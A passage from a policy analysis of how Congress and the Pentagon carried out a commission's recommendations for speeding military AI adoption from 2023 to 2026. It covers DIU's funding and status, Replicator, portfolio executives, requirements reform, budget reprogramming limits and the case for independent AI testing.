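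An exercise may not reveal much about an AI system's reliability. The hypothetical boat-spotting software from 2022 might work well on clear June days but miss boats in winter fog, or mistake fishing boats for attack craft in a region missing from its training data. Opponents will also try to fool it. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) recounts that US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees.

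### Speed and testing

The case for adopting AI quickly is that delay is also risky. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns against treating AI as a technology that needs more research before wide use. The Pentagon's workforce is shrinking, so the department could end up with too few people to work as it used to and without the AI tools it needs to work differently.

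Battlefield results partly support this argument. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, cites an estimate from Ukraine that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, although the strikes are still imprecise. The US military can also move quickly when it wants to. SpektreWorks, a small company, won a $30 million contract for a cheap attack drone in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

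The case for testing has become more urgent since the commission finished its work. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its offices to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release and set up a board that can waive testing rules not required by law. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the department cannot evaluate models at that pace. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the department's independent testing office roughly in half, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programs from its oversight list. Chaudhry works on AI safety at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, but the article supports faster adoption as well as better testing.

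Its main example is Maven, a Palantir system that helps the military find and select targets. In Army evaluations as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. It may have improved a great deal since then, but the Pentagon has no independent benchmark to measure this. Its use has grown greatly. During the war with Iran in 2026, US forces used Maven, with Anthropic's Claude model built in, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

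Sources disagree about the role of AI in a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children. Newsweek (November 2026) described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India (September 2026).

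Two older accidents show more clearly how people can come to trust a machine too much. In 2003, Patriot air defense batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely automatically, and their crews had learned to accept the system's output. The Patriot had been tested for decades by then, so testing alone would not have been enough to prevent the shootdowns. Crews also needed a way to question the output when the system's assumptions were wrong.

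Kane and Chaudhry argue that testing speeds up adoption in the long run, because commanders will not use systems they distrust. Steckler makes a similar argument. This is plausible, but neither publication measures whether well-tested systems spread faster. Maven is a counterexample, since the military used it on a huge scale without published evidence of its current accuracy. The stronger reason to test is to prevent mistakes that could kill people, and it applies even when commanders are happy to use the system.

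Much of this conflict is avoidable, because many of the delays that frustrate companies come from steps that do not test how well a product works. Security approval for government networks, for instance, can take 12 to 18 months, but it checks whether software endangers the network, not whether it gives correct answers. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up that approval and keep a separate, independent test of performance. Steckler likewise wants the Pentagon to modernize testing and oversight without eliminating them.

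The boat-spotting start-up could wait four years for a requirement and a budget line, the kind of delay the commission criticized, without anyone measuring whether its software can tell a fishing boat from an attack craft at night. The Navy could remove most of that wait and still spend a few weeks testing the software. It would then need to repeat the test whenever the company updated the software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends this kind of continuous testing, with shared tasks and measures so that officials can compare models and track changes. The commission could have made such a test a condition of its $250 million fund and still kept the 180-day deadline for allocating the money.

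## What Congress and the Pentagon did with the recommendations, 2023 to 2026

In its final report of January 2024, the commission wrote that Congress or the Pentagon had implemented six of its ten recommendations "fully or in part" by November 2023. It did not say which six. It listed actions under all ten, but many were provisions in House or Senate bills that could still change, because Congress had not yet agreed on the NDAA or the appropriations act for 2024 when the commission compiled the list.

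Other entries were weaker. On reprogramming, the main sign of progress was that another body, the Commission on PPBE Reform, was considering it. McNamara and colleagues noted that its interim report mentioned reprogramming 215 times. They also listed a meeting of program executive officers, a congressional hearing and a letter from industry. These show that people in Washington were discussing the same problems, but none changed how the Pentagon buys anything.

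In an October 2024 update comparing the list with the final law, the Atlantic Council marked two Senate proposals as "Not in final bill", one to help small-business research projects move into production and one for a $20 million pilot program for public-private partnerships. Instead of extending the STRATFI program to the Army and Navy as proposed, the law provided for a briefing to Congress on what an extension would do. The update still listed a $1 billion House fund for DIU that negotiators had replaced seven months earlier.

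The table shows what had happened to each recommendation by December 2026.

| What the commission asked for | What happened | Still open or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Five trial portfolios | The Navy began a pilot in 2023, and the Pentagon introduced portfolio executives from late 2025 | How freely the executives can move money |
| 2. At least 200 fewer budget lines a year | Senate appropriators supported the idea | The October 2024 update reported no reduction |
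| 3. Notice to Congress instead of prior approval | The dollar threshold rose from $10 million to $15 million | Prior approval and the 20 percent limit still applied in fiscal 2026 |
| 4. DIU under the deputy secretary, with more money | DIU moved under the secretary in 2023 and received nearly $1 billion for 2024 | The technology chief has supervised DIU since 2026 |
| 5. Easier access to grants and private capital | The services and the research agency DARPA opened small-business grants to firms with majority venture capital ownership | STRATFI for the Army and Navy |
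| 6. More procurement money, lighter rules, faster clearances | DIU planned a trial of faster clearances in 2026 | Results of the trial, and how far money and accounting rules have shifted |
| 7. Short budget documents and a searchable tool | The Commission on PPBE Reform backed a common format and electronic delivery | Appropriators are still asking for more detail |
| 8. A $250 million fund for products proven in exercises | Congress gave more money to DIU and to an existing fielding fund | The link to exercises and the 180-day deadline |
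| 9. More groups like the Space Development Agency | The Navy set up a Disruptive Capabilities Office, and the Pentagon started Replicator | Whether new groups deliver by 2027 |
| 10. A team, set up by September 2024, to modernize the requirements process | Congress ordered reform by October 2025, and the Pentagon replaced JCIDS | Whether approval is now faster |

In March 2025 Matthew Kroenig, an Atlantic Council official, said that policymakers had adopted more than 70 percent of the recommendations, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Software is eating the DoD*. That figure is plausible only if pilots or partial changes count as adoption.

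Kroenig was speaking at the launch of the final report from a successor panel, the Commission on Software-Defined Warfare, which Esper also co-chaired. The panel recommended buying commercial software by default and removing restrictions on which funds can pay for software. Its sponsors again included Booz Allen Hamilton, Primer AI, Peraton and Accrete AI, and the magazine repeated its criticism that the sponsors would profit from the advice.

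### DIU's position and money

In March 2023, Esper and James called for DIU to report to the deputy secretary of defense in *To deter conflict, the Pentagon must accelerate innovation adoption*, published in The Hill. On April 4 the Pentagon announced that DIU would report to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin instead, and that Doug Beck, an Apple vice president, would run it. Eight days later the commission published its interim report, which still recommended that DIU report to the deputy secretary.

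That timing makes it hard to credit the report for the change, although the co-chairs may have helped to build support for it. One of the other reasons to act was that DIU's previous director, Mike Brown, had left in September 2022, citing a lack of support from Pentagon leaders, as Albon reported. DIU had also reported to the secretary before, from 2016 to 2018, according to AIP's *Appropriators Square Off Over Defense Innovation Reform*. After the change, Congress put the direct line into law through section 913 of the NDAA for 2024, as DIU's director told the House Armed Services Committee.

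The commission had asked for "adequate resources" for DIU without naming a sum. House appropriators, led by Ken Calvert, proposed $1 billion for a "hedge portfolio" of cheap commercial systems, such as drones and satellites, that DIU would manage. The final act of March 2024 dropped the hedge portfolio but kept most of the money. DIU received $983 million, up from $191 million a year earlier, according to C4ISRNET's *Defense Innovation Unit would get major funding boost in spending bill* (2024). SpaceNews counted $945 million, up from $107 million, probably because it included fewer accounts. About $589 million of that was for "fielding", or getting successful prototypes into use.

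Negotiators also removed a House requirement that each service appoint a leader for work with nontraditional companies. Instead, each service secretary only had to identify an organization with "proven competence" in working with commercial firms.

Congress was more eager to fund DIU than the Pentagon was, although the commission had often presented Congress's budget rules as an obstacle to new technology. The Pentagon requested $104.7 million for 2024. A year after Austin's decision, it requested only $109.6 million for 2025, while the House panel proposed more than $1.3 billion, according to Defense Daily's *House Defense Appropriators Again Generous With Funding Recommendation For DIU*.

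The extra money also partly met the commission's proposal for a $250 million fund. The 2024 act increased funding for a separate program, Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies, which helps companies cross the valley of death, according to the House Appropriations Committee. The boat-spotting start-up could have benefited from either source. But Congress passed the act nearly six months into the fiscal year, and a bridge fund in the same act would have been delayed too.

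DIU's independence became less clear in August 2025, when Beck left abruptly. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took over temporarily. He said DIU would stay independent and continue to report to the secretary (Maher, 2025, *Pentagon tech chief says DIU will continue to report to SECDEF*).

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Michael "overall supervision" of DIU, including its strategy and budget. His memo, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), uses the administration's newer name for the Pentagon, the Department of War. Hegseth also wrote that DIU's director would keep the relationships with the secretary and deputy secretary that the law provides. Five days later the Pentagon named Owen West, a former assistant secretary, as director.

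Officials have since described the arrangement in two ways. Michael (2026) told a House subcommittee in May that Hegseth had realigned DIU "under my leadership". In October, an unnamed official said that DIU's new acting director, Travis Metz, reported directly to Hegseth (Vincent, 2026, *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’*). Both accounts can be true, since the director has a direct line to the secretary but Michael oversees the plans and money.

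This partly reverses the 2023 change, in which Austin took DIU away from the undersecretary for research and engineering. Hegseth gave that office back much of its control. The direct line probably survived because Congress had written it into law.

DIU's work has also narrowed. West cut DIU's technology portfolios from seven to three: drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs", which connect sensors to weapons. The commission had wanted DIU to find commercial products for the whole department.

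DIU has also moved closer to what the commission wanted. In August 2026 West created the Bridge Program to remove obstacles for commercial companies (Edwards, 2026, *Defense Innovation Unit Unveils Bridge Program*). The program began with the secure workspace that companies need for classified projects, and plans for four shared facilities already had funding. The next month DIU announced a trial contract to speed up security clearances for start-ups (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). The commission had asked for faster clearances by September 2024.

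### Replicator

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator in August 2023, with a target of fielding thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. DIU had a central role. Replicator shows that Pentagon leaders could set an ambitious goal, but it is uncertain how many systems the military had received by the deadline.

The commission counted Replicator as progress toward copying the Space Development Agency. The two are only loosely similar, because the agency is permanent and Replicator was a temporary effort with a deadline. McNamara and colleagues did not report that Hicks had cited the commission. The Navy's Disruptive Capabilities Office is a better example, because it was meant to bring together the Navy's Unmanned Task Force and related autonomy groups, much as the commission suggested.

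*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, both offensive and defensive. Vincent reports that West left DIU in October to run that portfolio and to test a new way of buying drones. Hegseth had just announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which West will also help set up. Metz has led a separate billion-dollar program called Drone Dominance. All of these efforts continue Replicator's general aim, but it is unclear whether any formally replaced it.

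### Portfolios

The commission's strongest claim to credit is for a Navy pilot program. In September 2023, the Navy's acquisition chief cited the commission when choosing the program executive officer for integrated warfare systems to test portfolio management. The commission had wanted five such officers across the military. In its update a year later, the Atlantic Council said only that the officer would "explore" new practices.

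US Cyber Command planned something similar. Its acquisition executive, Khoi Nguyen, said in January 2024 that the goal was more freedom to move money within a budget line, according to Breaking Defense's *While DoD progresses on innovative tech, more work left to be done*. The article links this plan to the commission's proposal but does not quote Nguyen crediting the commission.

The larger change came under Hegseth. On November 7, 2025, he announced an overhaul of acquisition in a strategy and three memos, which Defense Acquisition Magazine reprinted in *Acquisition News and Highlights* (2026). In his January memo he wrote that the Pentagon had created "Portfolio Acquisition Executives with real authority and accountability". Starting with the 2028 budget, each executive must set aside money for adding new technology quickly.

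This reserve could help a company like the boat-spotting start-up. If the company demonstrated its software in late 2027, the executive responsible for ship sensors might already have money for a product nobody had planned for. But the 2028 fiscal year begins in October 2027, and Hegseth's memo requires the reserve to follow appropriations law, so Congress will still decide how large the reserve is and what it can pay for.

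Hegseth's use of portfolio executives goes well beyond the five trials the commission proposed, and his January memo does not mention the commission. The Section 809 Panel had already recommended managing programs as portfolios in 2019, and William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief in 2023, also promoted the approach publicly. The commission probably helped keep the idea under discussion, but the Navy pilot is the only portfolio reform explicitly linked to its report.

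### Requirements

Section 811 of the NDAA for 2024 gave the Pentagon until October 2025 to modernize its requirements process. It called for shorter documents and quicker approval for programs smaller than a major weapons program, a category that would include most AI software. It also required the Pentagon to involve companies and its own laboratories. Modigliani, who helped write the commission's report, expected the reform to be especially difficult because so many organizations had a stake in the old process, according to Federal News Network.

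McNamara and colleagues described an earlier Senate version of this provision as "consistent with the commission's interim report". Lofgren had left the project to work for the Senate Armed Services Committee, which wrote the Senate bill. He could have carried the commission's ideas into the law, but his move does not establish who wrote the provision or why the committee adopted it. The House also had doubts about the requirements process and asked GAO to study it.

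The Pentagon went further than the law required and ended JCIDS in August 2025. Hegseth later wrote that the department had replaced its old requirements processes with "a system connecting operational problems directly to resources". Under his January memo, an office called the Mission Engineering and Integration Activity tells companies about the military's most important problems, and DIU helps program offices adopt products that companies have already built.

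For the boat-spotting start-up, this could mean that the Navy starts with the problem of finding small boats, without first having to describe the software in detail. The commission had wanted a similar change, and had also wanted senior leaders to step in on slow requirements, which would have made delays visible. It is too early to say that the Navy can now approve such a product faster, because there are no approval times for the new system to compare with the estimated 852 days under the old one.

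### Budget rules

Congress acted least on the recommendations to change budget rules, even though they would have given program managers the most freedom. In fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon still needed prior approval to move more than $15 million or 20 percent of a budget line, whichever was less, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*. The dollar limit had been $10 million in 2023.

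The increase helps only with budget lines above $50 million. Officials can move $15 million instead of $10 million on a $100 million line, but still only $4 million on a $20 million line, because the 20 percent limit applies first. New technology often has small budget lines, so officials who buy from start-ups may have gained nothing. The limits apply to the total moved into or out of a line, so officials cannot avoid them by splitting a large shift into smaller ones.

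The commission had proposed either 30 days' notice or much higher thresholds, but Congress adopted neither. In the commission's example, a service that wanted to move $50 million to speed up production would still have to wait for the committees to agree. The new limit is also lower than the thresholds the Commission on PPBE Reform recommended.

The Commission on PPBE Reform had more influence over budget reform because Congress had created it to make recommendations. The deputy secretary of defense ordered the Pentagon to adopt every step from its 2023 interim report that could begin at once. The NDAA for 2025 then set up a team from several parts of the department to carry out the commission's recommendations, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Summary of the Fiscal Year 2025 National Defense Authorization Act*. In the Atlantic Council's October 2024 update, the evidence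 of progress on all three budget proposals was that the Commission on PPBE Reform had recommended them too. The two panels shared two members, and their agreement does not show that the Atlantic Council's commission changed anyone's mind.

Some in Congress supported reducing the number of budget lines. Senate appropriators backed the goal but wanted the Pentagon to coordinate any mergers with them before the 2025 budget request. In the NDAA for 2025, Congress also asked the Army to propose merging its funding lines for small drones. These steps are modest compared with the commission's target of 200 lines a year.

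Congress was cautious partly because the Pentagon had not given it enough information, as the 2026 appropriations act shows. Lawmakers had already provided $23 billion for Golden Dome, a planned missile defense shield and one of the Pentagon's largest new programs, but complained that they had not received complete budget details. They ordered a spending plan for each budget line and, from 2028, a separate volume of budget documents. The commission had proposed that Congress loosen its control in return for better information, which Congress did not have for Golden Dome.

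### Early results

The reforms have clarified the Pentagon's intentions but have not yet sped up deliveries overall. In 2026 the Ronald Reagan Institute, a policy organization, raised its grade for how clearly the Pentagon acts as a customer from D+ to B-. It kept its grade for defense modernization at D, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Policy Reforms Boost Innovation Base, Report Finds* (2026). The average time to deliver a major program had grown by 18 months since 2024.

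That average is a poor test of the new rules because major programs often begin many years before delivery, and the institute published its grades only months after Hegseth's overhaul. The average is also a poor guide to AI software, which can be much smaller and quicker to deliver. The share of committed Pentagon money that went to newer and nontraditional companies is more useful for the commission's purpose. That share was growing but still less than 1 percent.

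A shortage of skilled staff may limit what the reforms can do. McNally and Gansberger (2026), in *To Implement Acquisition Transformation, Empower Military Mavericks*, argue that the Pentagon has had the legal authority for a decade to buy commercial technology quickly, but has too few people who know how to use that authority. They want DIU to train service members as experts and send them back to their services to teach others. They also want time at DIU to help a military career, because they say many of the people who built the unit sacrificed their own careers to do so.

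Most of the commission's proposals concerned rules, money and organization, but it also recommended better training and more military staff for DIU. In their statement on the 2026 act, congressional appropriators warned that recent cuts to the acquisition workforce could slow the reforms, and gave the Pentagon 180 days to produce a staffing plan. They were especially concerned about contracting officers and financial managers, who have to make the faster purchasing methods work.
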